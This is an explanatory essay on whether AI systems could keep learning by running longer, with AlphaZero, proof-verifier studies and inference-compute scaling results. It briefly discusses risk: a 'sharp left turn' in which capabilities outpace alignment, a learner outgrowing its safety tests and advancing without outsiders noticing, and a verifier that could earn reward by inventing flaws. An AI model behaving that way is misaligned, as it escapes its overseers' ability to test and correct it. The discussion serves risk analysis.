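# Whether AI Systems Could Learn to Solve New Problems by Running Longer, and What That Would Mean for Catastrophic Risk

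## Learning by running: AlphaZero, mathematicians and language models

An open-ended learner is a system whose lasting competence keeps rising the longer it runs, in any domain, without people giving it new data. Writers on AI safety often call this ability autonomous learning. Humans have it, at least in groups, since they developed physics and mathematics without anyone teaching them. People disagree about whether AI systems could have it too, and how dangerous that would make them.

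Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, framed the dispute with two examples, first in a LessWrong comment on Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and again at the start of his long review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). One is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and got better the longer its developers trained it. The other is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens, who come out with more and better mathematics than they went in with, though nobody sent in any new material. Byrnes wrote in the comment that the language models of the time had basically nothing like this. Pope's essay is dated 11 April 2023, well over a year before OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model to get heavy training in step-by-step reasoning, so the comment describes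 an earlier generation of systems. In the review, Byrnes kept the claim but put it more cautiously.

### How AlphaZero gets better

The core of AlphaZero is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that improves the weights using only the rules of the game.

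For any board position, the network outputs **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches by simulating many continuations from the current position. At each branch it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to positions with a high *v*. How often the search tried each move from the current position determines a new set of probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than **p** because they take account of the search results.

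The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game is over. The rules then settle the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Finally an update nudges the weights, written θ, in the direction that reduces this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate of the outcome gets closer to the real outcome. The middle term shrinks as its immediate move probabilities get closer to those the search produced. The last term, with *c* a constant, discourages very large weights. The next games use the new weights, so a better network improves the search, and a better search gives the network something better to imitate. An earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, let a new network take over only after it had won more than 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero has no such test and keeps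 updating a single network.

Silver and colleagues ran the loop for 700,000 updates, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion program, after four hours of training. In shogi (Japanese chess), it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours, and in Go it passed the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Lee Sedol after eight. The fully trained chess program then played a hundred games against Stockfish at a minute a move, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

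AlphaZero needed only four hours partly because of its hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks, and four hours on 5,000 chips is more than two years on one. A Physics Forums thread, *Mind boggling machine learning results from AlphaZero*, puts the chess training at 44 million games. A forum is a weak source, but the figure is plausible, since 700,000 training batches of 4,096 positions come to about 2.9 billion positions, or some 65 per game. AlphaZero therefore learned in little time but needed vastly more games than any human master plays.

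AlphaZero still acquired real chess knowledge. Silver and colleagues found that it independently discovered the twelve most popular openings in an online database of human games and played each of them often during training.

The AlphaZero example is limited in two ways. First, chess has a ceiling. Silver and colleagues note the common belief that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and once a program plays perfectly, more training cannot improve it. Mathematics has no known ceiling. Second, each trained copy is narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good outcomes), credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy cannot play Go.

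AlphaZero also has a checker, an outside procedure that reliably determines whether an answer is right. Byrnes points out that its chess simulator includes a checkmate detector, which gives it unlimited and perfectly reliable feedback on its own play. Programmers have test suites as checkers, and mathematicians now have proof assistants such as Lean, software that confirms whether a formal proof is valid. But people built modern mathematics without proof assistants. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know, and that sense improved as they worked.

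### What a language model keeps

AlphaZero began with no human games, whereas a language model begins with as much human writing as its developers can usefully collect. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. The model gets most of its knowledge of grammar, chemistry, law and other subjects from this stage, called pretraining. Longer pretraining does not improve a language model the way longer training improved AlphaZero, because extra passes over the same text soon stop helping, as Byrnes observed in the 2023 comment.

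Later in that exchange he compared two ways to spend a week trying to come up with a good new experiment in AI. You could read papers that someone else picks at random, spending exactly one second on each word, or you could follow whatever looked promising, reread the confusing parts, and sometimes just think. Pretraining, he said, looks a lot like the first. His opponent in the thread agreed that the second way is better for a person, but thought that for the AI systems that then existed, most of the computing power would still do more good in plain text prediction than in anything resembling self-directed study.

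After pretraining, developers usually train the model with reinforcement learning. One form, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, is close to AlphaZero's method. The model works through problems whose answers a checker can confirm, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers hope this reasoning will carry over to problems without a checker. In 2025, Byrnes judged that it did to some extent for new scientific and technical problems. He had also heard that the same models got slightly worse at poetry, but he was unsure what to make of it.

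During part of a language model's training, running longer produces better weights, but people choose the problems and decide when to stop. After the developers release the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them.

Within a single run, the context window serves as a kind of memory. It is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, any documents, and the model's own reasoning so far. When the run ends, this text is lost unless a person or program saves it to be read in again later. A released model that works on mathematics for a month may well produce new theorems in its transcript, but its weights will be the same on the last day as on the first.

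Byrnes's complaint in the review is about this gap between noticing a mistake and retaining the correction. He grants that language models can judge ideas and that their written reasoning often shows them catching their own mistakes. But a person who realises that a belief makes no sense drops it for good, and a healthy science removes the mistake from its next textbook, so students start from the corrected version. In the models publicly available when he wrote, corrections could accumulate only within a context window or during training, which stays partly anchored to what humans already know. He joked that his information might be several hours out of date.

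### Thinking longer, learning, and redesign

"Running longer" can mean different things, and arguments about AI often confuse them. Silver and colleagues measured two of them in AlphaZero. They plotted the program's strength against the number of training updates and, after training had finished, against the number of seconds it had for each move. AlphaZero played better with more time per move, and it gained more from the extra time than Stockfish did, even though it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

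A program that thinks for a minute about every move of a game starts the next game exactly as strong as it started the last. Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model spends on a task in this way. A language model might use it to produce a longer chain of reasoning, or to make a hundred attempts at one problem, from which a checker picks the one that works. This can be very powerful, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

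AlphaZero gained lasting skill from its training updates, as the mathematicians do from their month in the building. Thinking longer can contribute to this kind of learning. AlphaZero's update formula trained the network to give immediately an answer that it previously needed a search to find. The important question is whether a system has a step like this that turns an afternoon's thinking into permanent skill. AlphaZero had one during training, but a released language model in ordinary use does not.

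An AI might also redesign its own learning algorithm or build a successor with a better one, which people usually call recursive self-improvement. Pope treats AI that contributes to AI research as one of two ways progress could still accelerate suddenly, with a sharp upward kink around the time AI contributions exceed human ones. Readers often assume that anyone worried about a sudden jump must have this in mind.

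Byrnes means learning that lasts. In a reply to a reader of the 2025 review, he used humans to explain this, in case the reader thought he meant automated AI research. Humans have much the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they made stone tools then and make nuclear weapons now. No outside intelligence gave them larger brains or a new curriculum along the way. Language models improve much faster, but they do so because human engineers keep giving them more layers, new data and new training methods. In Byrnes's view, an AI could improve a great deal without any change to its algorithm, as AlphaZero did within chess, where its learning rule stayed the same throughout.

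Pope disagrees with Byrnes about a good deal, but his essay supports this part of Byrnes's argument. He writes that evolution made very few changes to the brain's architecture while culture took humans far past their ancestors, and that humans have so far been unable to make any changes themselves. The figure of 100,000 years is open to dispute, because the brain's internal organisation may have kept evolving after skulls reached their modern size. But the argument would hold over a much shorter span, since farming and cities go back only about 12,000 years and almost everything Byrnes has in mind is more recent.

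### Why it might matter

AlphaZero had lasting learning in one game at a time. Byrnes thinks a machine that had it in every domain, as people do, would be a different kind of thing from a system that merely knows a lot. In his view, the defining feature of artificial general intelligence is that it can start without knowing how to do something and work out the method for itself.

Pope doubts that a system could get so far on its own. He expects AIs to have trouble extending their competence to a new domain without gathering new data from it, much as scientific theory makes limited progress without experiments. This is a fair point about the locked building, because mathematicians are the most favourable case. Chemists would learn much less in a month without a laboratory. Byrnes replies that much of the evidence is already in published papers that nobody has analysed properly, and that some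 scientists learn far more from each measurement than others. If he is right, cutting off new data would slow an open-ended learner but not stop it.

For catastrophic risk, the first effect would be to make safety tests less informative. Developers test a model before they release it, and the results apply to the released model partly because its weights are the ones they tested. After a month of running, an open-ended learner would be a somewhat different system, with knowledge that its testers never examined and options that neither they nor it had considered. Some researchers predict a "sharp left turn" at this stage, in which an AI's abilities would extend far beyond its training but its alignment with what people want from it would not keep up.

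The other concern is speed. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the champion chess program in an afternoon, and it was among the first working systems of its type. Byrnes cited this in 2023 as a reason to expect that lasting learning might also take off quickly once somebody made it work stably in a general system. Pope accepted that AI progress could accelerate sharply, but he expected a smaller jump, relative to what came before, than the one culture gave humans. He also thought developers would have room to run experiments along the way.

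## How a system can generate, judge and build on its own ideas

An open-ended learner has to come up with ideas, tell the good ones from the bad, and keep the good ones for later work to build on. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes takes these three ingredients from evolution and calls them generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. He argues that science, technology and an individual's own learning all depend on them.

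### The ingredients in four systems

Evolution generates variation through mutation and the reshuffling of genes. It selects because some organisms leave more offspring than others. It accumulates improvements because offspring inherit the genes that worked, so new mutations arise in organisms that already have them. None of this requires understanding, but Byrnes notes that evolution is limited to problems that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error.

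In science, people propose ideas, and others reject those that fail an experiment or clash with well-established results. Textbooks pass on the rest, so a student can learn in one term what took a century to work out.

AlphaZero can generate, judge and build on its own ideas within the one game it is trained to play. Its search generates lines of play, the rules determine who wins, and training updates the network's weights based on the results. The network also estimates the expected result from each position, *v*, which gives the system a second way to judge its play. This estimate improves along with its play because training keeps correcting it against final results.

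A language model generates ideas faster than anyone can read them, and it can often judge them. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards combines generating ideas, judging them and building on them, but in ordinary use the model has no lasting way to build on its ideas.

Pope's case against a sudden jump focuses on how ideas spread. Humans transmit ideas at a far higher bandwidth than other animals do, and language models already do too, so he sees no reason to expect AI to repeat the leap that separated humans from other apes. Byrnes thinks this argument leaves out selection and accumulation. In his view, an AI that only generates and transmits ideas can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, as long as people select the good ideas and build on them. Otherwise nonsense piles up, and his example is the flood of misleading AI-generated pictures in image search results.

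### Judging better than producing

Pope argued that to teach itself a subject, a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce a large batch, score them all, and train on the best. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed a related principle in *Self Verification, The Key to AI*, an essay written long before today's chatbots. He held that what an AI can learn, and keep correct, is limited by what it can check without human help.

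*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts the reasons judging can be easier than producing into factual, computational and aesthetic. Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it unprompted, checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one, and plenty of people can recognise great prose without being able to write any. But aesthetic judgement is harder to test, because nobody can mark it right or wrong the way they can mark a sudoku. Judging whether an idea in philosophy makes sense looks closer to the aesthetic case.

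Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the condition into a number. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers that a model *f* gives, such as the share that are correct. A judge *g* gives each answer a score, written *û*, and a rule *w* turns the score into a decision to keep the answer or drop it. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that this filtering brings:

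$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

If the model then trains on the answers that survived, its next version improves by at least the gap, minus a term ε for whatever the training fails to copy:

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \mathrm{gap}(f_t,g) - \varepsilon$$

On this definition, Pope's condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Even a poor judge will bring some gain in the first round of training, as long as its approval matches correctness more often than chance would.

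Even a very crude judge can be good enough. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes one that samples many answers to the same question and picks the most common. On three test sets, the most common answer was right more often than a single answer. This kind of voting works when the model's right answers match and its wrong answers differ from one another. It fails when the model usually makes the same mistake, and it has no obvious use for comparing essays, which never match word for word.

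### What a noisy judge lets through

A system can start improving if its judge accepts sound ideas even slightly more often than unsound ones, but building on the accepted ideas requires a much larger gap. Suppose the system produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are sound, and its judge accepts 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones. The judge accepts 9 sound ideas and 99 unsound ones, so only about 8% of the accepted ideas are sound, even though the judge is right 90% of the time.

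Before judging, the odds that an idea is sound are 1 to 99. The judge accepts 90% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones. Judging multiplies the odds by the ratio of those rates, 9, which gives 1 to 11, so about 8% of accepted ideas are sound. Accepting every sound idea would raise that share only to 9%. Rejecting more unsound ideas helps far more. If the judge accepted only 0.1% of them, it would pass about 1 unsound idea for every 9 sound ones, so about 90% of accepted ideas would be sound.

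Even if 90% of accepted ideas are sound, a result that depends on all ten of its ideas being sound has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of holding. With the original judge, the chance is about one in 62 billion. To make a ten-idea result 90% reliable, the judge would have to accept only about one in every 10,000 unsound ideas.

This calculation underestimates the reliability of human knowledge, because it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody rechecks earlier work. Mathematicians often have several ways to prove the same theorem, and a false step tends to cause problems later that lead people to look for the mistake. But a learner can correct its errors this way only if it can find a bad idea among its old ones and remove it along with whatever it built on that idea.

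Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give a real example of a noisy judge in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. People could determine whether 200 of these were correct, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. So the verifier passed a wrong answer on at least a fifth of the problems for which the agent had no correct answer.

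Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the question Erdős meant. The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, usually because the database had misstated a problem or the agent had misread a definition. A proof assistant would not have caught these, because it checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, not whether that statement matches the intended problem.

Newer models are still imperfect judges of proofs written in prose. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two sets of difficult proofs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 81% to 86%. A judge that scored 85% on both would multiply the odds by less than 6, which is worse than the judge in the example.

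Judging every idea several times would help most if the judge made independent mistakes on each pass, but real judges tend to make the same mistakes. With independent mistakes, three passes by the example's judge would each multiply the odds that an idea is sound by 9. Of the ideas that survived, 88% would be sound, though about a quarter of the sound ideas would be lost. On a set of 200 proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had labelled step by step, all four models mislabelled the same 26. If their errors had been unrelated, that would have happened with about one proof or none. Wrong labels in the answer key may explain some of this overlap, since an audit of the labelling method judged that over 40% of the steps flagged for the two most common types of mathematical error were sound. But they are unlikely to explain all of it.

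Shared mistakes also limit what a system can gain by training on the ideas that its judge passes. Suppose the system in the example learns to produce only ideas like the 108 survivors. If the judge errs at random, the share of sound ideas rises from 8% to 45% in the next round and 88% in the one after. If the judge always passes the same kinds of unsound idea, it passes every idea the system now produces, sound or unsound, and the share stays at 8%.

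Experiments have looked more like the second outcome. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, judging and retraining, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds for models of every size, and the answers became less varied. The smallest models had no gap at the start, although they got a fair number of answers right. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and judged each answer once, so later models may take longer to stall. The reason for stalling would apply to any judge that stays fixed while the system learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly.

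### Whether judgement can improve without a checker

Byrnes accepts Pope's condition as part of the explanation, but he thinks it leaves out people's most remarkable ability. People can improve their judgement even without ground truth, meaning an outside standard that settles who is right, as mathematicians did when they worked without proof assistants. A learner with this ability can exceed the limit that a fixed judge would set.

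He compares discernment to the loss function in machine learning, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Discernment can leave you confused and dissatisfied for a very long time, but it lets you recognise the better idea when it arrives. His example is Alexander Grothendieck, who wrote that he felt like a "dumb ox" next to colleagues who picked up new ideas as if at play. Grothendieck went on to rebuild the foundations of a large part of mathematics. Producing ideas quickly and judging them well are evidently different talents, and on this account Grothendieck owed more to his judgement.

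Mathematicians have more ground truth to correct them than Byrnes's description suggests, though. They can work out small cases by hand, and false claims in mathematics tend to produce contradictions. His claim is harder to establish for fields where a false idea can survive indefinitely without anything showing that it is false.

Two projects have made AI judges better at assessing proofs written in ordinary language, and they relied on ground truth to different degrees. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that language models often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws, and were especially likely to call a proof correct if they had just written it. The researchers asked mathematicians to score a collection of proofs as 0, ½ or 1, and trained a verifier to match the scores.

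The verifier could get full reward by giving the right score and making up the flaws, so the researchers trained another judge to check whether the flaws it reported were real. Checking reported flaws is easier than finding them. The researchers then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly.

As the proofs improved, the verifier began to miss flaws. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof, kept the flaws that a majority of follow-up checks confirmed, and used the results as training labels for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, these replaced all human labels. This resembles AlphaZero's update, because the model learns from slow, compute-intensive judging to judge better at the first attempt.

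The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts, not the system's own verifier, graded its answers. This is good evidence that a judge can keep improving for a while after people stop supplying labels. It is weaker evidence for Byrnes's stronger claim, because experts' scores had shaped both judges at the start and competition problems have known solutions.

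Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a checker throughout training and removed it afterwards. They had a model write each step of a proof twice, in ordinary prose and in the formal language Lean. Lean checked the formal version, and its verdict became the label for the prose. A small model trained on about 10,000 such proofs learned to judge prose alone. Its balanced accuracy on proofs of olympiad problems rose from 54%, hardly better than guessing, to 66%. So a skill learned with a checker can carry over to material without one, at least within mathematics. It is much less certain whether it would carry over to economics.

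### Experiment and discernment

Selection can rely on new outside evidence, such as a bridge collapsing or a drug failing its trial, or on discernment, which uses no new evidence. Evolution selects purely by outside evidence, mathematics without proof assistants relies almost entirely on discernment, and most human inquiry mixes the two.

Pope doubts that AIs could get far without new data, and he sees few routes to a fast takeoff. One is for AIs to gather new data deliberately, for instance by running cycles of biology experiments much faster than human scientists do. Byrnes thinks it would be a serious mistake to measure an AI's progress by counting its experiments and training runs. In his metaphor, evidence is the fuel, and discernment is the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth doing and work out what the results mean.

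This disagreement affects how easily people could monitor an AI's progress. If Pope is right, they could follow it by watching the AI's laboratory orders and computing bills. If Byrnes is right, a system could move well ahead of human knowledge while doing little that outsiders would notice.

Byrnes raises an objection to his own view. He lists moral philosophy, economics, military strategy, law and AI safety among the fields that lack ground truth. An imagined cynic in his review points out that these same fields are a mess and have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. When they do improve, the cynic says, it is because real-world results force the change, as when armies abandon an old strategy after enough defeats or badly run companies go bankrupt. If the cynic is right, human discernment may not be worth much without evidence.

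He answers that there is some truth in this, but that the cynic overstates it. He also considers it a side issue, because an AI could run the whole loop on evidence, discernment or any mixture of the two. In his view, evidence also settles arguments between people. Some researchers work out the truth early from hints, then collect more direct evidence until the others have to give in. Philosophy has no such way of ending an argument, so bad ideas survive there. The people who hold them get promoted and hire others like themselves, and the field's standards drift.

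If this is right, the trouble in philosophy is largely social, and individual philosophers may understand a good deal that their field has never agreed on. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because without ground truth an outsider cannot reliably identify the philosophers with good discernment, and every camp believes it has them. The objection also relies on a biased sample. People tend to stop calling a question philosophy once they find a dependable way to settle it, so the questions left in the field are mostly unsettled ones.

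An AI might avoid the social problem, because copies of one system wouldn't have rival careers to protect. But the copies would have the same blind spots, and the 26 proofs that fooled four different models suggest that even separately trained systems share many blind spots.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgement in AI safety research, a field that has no checker. In *TASTE*, they asked models which of two research proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human expert. The human figure is modest even though the researchers had already talked through their disagreements and the benchmark kept only judgements they held with strong confidence. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts,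 who could all be wrong about which research will turn out to be useful.

### Blind search with a perfect checker

A system with a perfect checker can do without discernment. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) stated that for any search problem whose answers are quick to check, there is an algorithm as fast as the best possible one, up to a constant factor and a small added term. The algorithm uses no knowledge of the subject and works by trying every program.

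*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains how universal search works. The task is to find an answer *y* that passes a test set by the problem *x*. For example, *x* could be a number and *y* a pair of factors whose product is *x*. Universal search runs all possible programs side by side and tests their outputs. A program *p* that is *l*(*p*) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−*l*(*p*)) of the computing time, so shorter programs get larger shares. The search stops at the first output that passes the test.

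The time bound follows directly. If a program gets one part in a thousand of the machine, it takes a thousand times longer to finish than it would alone. So for any program *p* that solves the problem,

$$\text{total time} \le 2^{l(p)} \times \big(\text{running time of } p + \text{time to check its answer}\big)$$

The factor depends on the length of the program and stays the same however large the problem grows, which is why Levin could call the method optimal. In practice, though, it makes the search far too slow. If a 30-bit program, which is shorter than four characters of ordinary text, could find and check the answer in one second, universal search might need 34 years. For a 40-bit program that was just as fast, it might need almost 35,000 years, and a million machines working together would make up for only 20 bits of program length.

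Universal search improves without limit as computing power grows, in every domain that has a fast checker. Given enough time, it would find a proof of any provable statement. But it learns nothing along the way, and nobody would call it intelligent. So when Byrnes says that an open-ended learner would be different in kind from today's systems, he must mean more than that it improves the longer it runs. It would also have to solve problems more efficiently, work in domains without a checker, or build on its earlier results.

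Better guesses make the search more efficient. A generator that finds the right idea once in a hundred tries needs about a hundred tries, while universal search might need a billion. This is a difference of degree, but a factor of ten million can decide whether a problem is solvable at all. With a perfect checker, the system from the worked example would do well, because it could discard the 990 unsound ideas and lose only the computing time spent on them.

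Domains without a checker are harder, because extra computing power doesn't fix a system's poor judgment. The system just produces more sound and unsound ideas in the same proportion. Hutter ran into a version of this limit. He designed an algorithm that avoids Levin's large multiplying factor by searching for proofs that a program is correct, but it needs an enormous fixed amount of computation at the start. It covers a wider range of problems, but he noted that it doesn't help with poorly specified ones, which in his sense include most questions in law or business.

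### What accumulation adds

Plain universal search starts from nothing on every problem. Schmidhuber built a version called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which takes on one task after another and reuses its earlier solutions where it can. The time bound shows how much time this might save. Suppose a problem needs a 60-bit program made of two 30-bit halves. Starting from scratch, the multiplying factor is 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion. But if the first half solves an easier problem, and later programs can call it up with a five-bit code, the factor is 2³⁰ for finding the first half and 2³⁵ for finding the code plus the second half. The total is over 30 million times smaller.

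The saving depends on having the right easier problem and a checker for it. Schmidhuber's system works through tasks in a sequence, while a research mathematician usually has to invent the intermediate steps. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, acknowledges that it measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. It cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas (intermediate results that help to prove a larger one) should be is often much harder than proving them. Lean can confirm many true lemmas that don't help with the larger proof, so choosing among them takes judgment even in mathematics, the one subject with a nearly perfect checker.

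To build on its own results, a system also needs to store them where new learning won't damage them. Neural networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. In June 2026 the news site The Decoder reported Sutton's view that useful concepts should become the foundation for the next stage of learning, and that the big missing prerequisite is reliable continual learning.

Models can also retain knowledge that they should have dropped. Davidson and colleagues trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, then changed the answers and trained the models again. The models gave the new cure when asked for one, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they accepted both the old and the new. Such a model has become a worse judge by learning, since it now approves an answer it has already replaced. The training text contained no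 statement that the old answers were wrong, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so a larger system might behave better. But a system that trained only on its discoveries, and never on its retractions, would have the same omission in its training text.

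## What today's models gain from a larger computing budget

A released language model's weights don't change as it works, so running longer helps only if the model uses test-time compute well. Newer models can benefit from very large amounts of it, but the gains vary greatly by type of task.

### Many attempts or one long one

A tester can use a computing budget in parallel or in series. In parallel, the model makes many separate attempts at a problem, each without access to the others. In series, it makes one long attempt, in which it can test an idea, notice a mistake and try something else. A long attempt soon outgrows the context window, so the software running the model periodically replaces the older text with a summary, a process called compaction.

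Parallel attempts are easy to analyse. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of solving the problem, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P(N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, *p*, is 0.01, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing a solution and 500 have a 99% chance. If *p* is 0, no number of attempts helps. A small test can't distinguish these cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each model six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all six runs about three times in four, so it would usually look the same as a model with no chance.

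The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct. Someone still has to find the correct answer, which is easy with an automatic checker and hard without one. In a review of ways to measure AI capability, METR quotes a 2024 finding by Brown and colleagues that, without an automatic checker, common methods of picking the best answer stopped giving better results after several hundred attempts.

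A benchmark averages over many problems, and *p* differs from one problem to the next. A model usually solves a problem once the number of attempts reaches about 1/*p*, so it needs roughly ten attempts when *p* is 0.1 and a thousand when *p* is 0.001. Suppose a benchmark has equally many problems in each tenfold band of *p*: a fifth between 1 and 0.1, a fifth between 0.1 and 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. Averaging *P*(*N*) over the whole benchmark then gives

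$$S(N)=\frac{1}{5\ln 10}\int_{10^{-5}}^{1}\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,dp\;\approx\;\frac{1}{5\ln 10}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\right)$$

The sum appears because the fraction under the integral equals 1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*N*−1), where *q* is 1 − *p*. The sum grows like the logarithm of *N*. On this benchmark the model would score 9% with one attempt, 25% with ten, 45% with a hundred and 65% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds about 20 points, until no bands are left.

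So a score can climb steadily with the logarithm of the budget without the model learning anything, because the problems vary in difficulty. Real tasks do seem to vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Large gains can take a huge number of tries. In figures that METR quotes, DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million.

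### The AI Security Institute's experiments

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most systematic tests of larger budgets. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study of hacking tasks with the security company Irregular. Older models had usually stopped improving early, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

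*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to other subjects. The study tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to a hundred tasks from each of five benchmarks. Every model attempted every task ten times. In five of the attempts it learned after each answer whether the answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. It could then submit again, up to 999 times, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

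The table gives the average gain from the largest budget that other testers commonly used to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
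| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Replies to health questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models. The two oldest levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving, though some of the newer models may have seen the problems in training. But long runs have since produced proofs for previously unsolved problems, so there is little doubt that larger budgets generally help.

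The evidence from hacking is stronger. McFadyen and colleagues drew on AISI's results for ten models on 71 short puzzles, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI's two published results for software engineering differ because they measure gains from different starting budgets. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI blog post about the same experiments, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The table shows gains of around one point or less because McFadyen and colleagues start from the top of the usual range, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. By that point,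 the models had already made most of their gains.

Together, the two results show that scores rise more slowly at larger budgets. If scores had kept rising by 25 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens would have added 3.4 points on TerminalBench, and going from 16 to 30 million would have added 6.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The measured gains were 1.3 and 0.3 points. AISI may have meant that each tenfold increase solves a quarter more tasks rather than adding 25 points, in which case the expected gains would be roughly 2 and 4 points. TerminalBench scores would then be close to a steady climb, but SWE-Bench Pro scores would still have flattened.

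Runs seldom failed because they ran out of tokens, at least when the model was told that its answers were wrong. Among failed runs with feedback, 99% on SWE-Bench Pro and 86% on FrontierMath ended because the model kept giving the same answer. These models had a reliable checker and plenty of budget left, but they had stopped producing new answers. A rule that let runs continue longer might have rescued a few of them. Still, this suggests that where checking is easy, generating ideas can be the bottleneck.

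McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. Newer models gained less from splitting than older ones did. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

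The formula for repeated attempts can't explain why a model does better in one long run, because it treats every attempt as a fresh start. The model must be using what it found earlier in the run. This is a kind of accumulation, but it lasts only until the run ends.

### Why HealthBench stopped early

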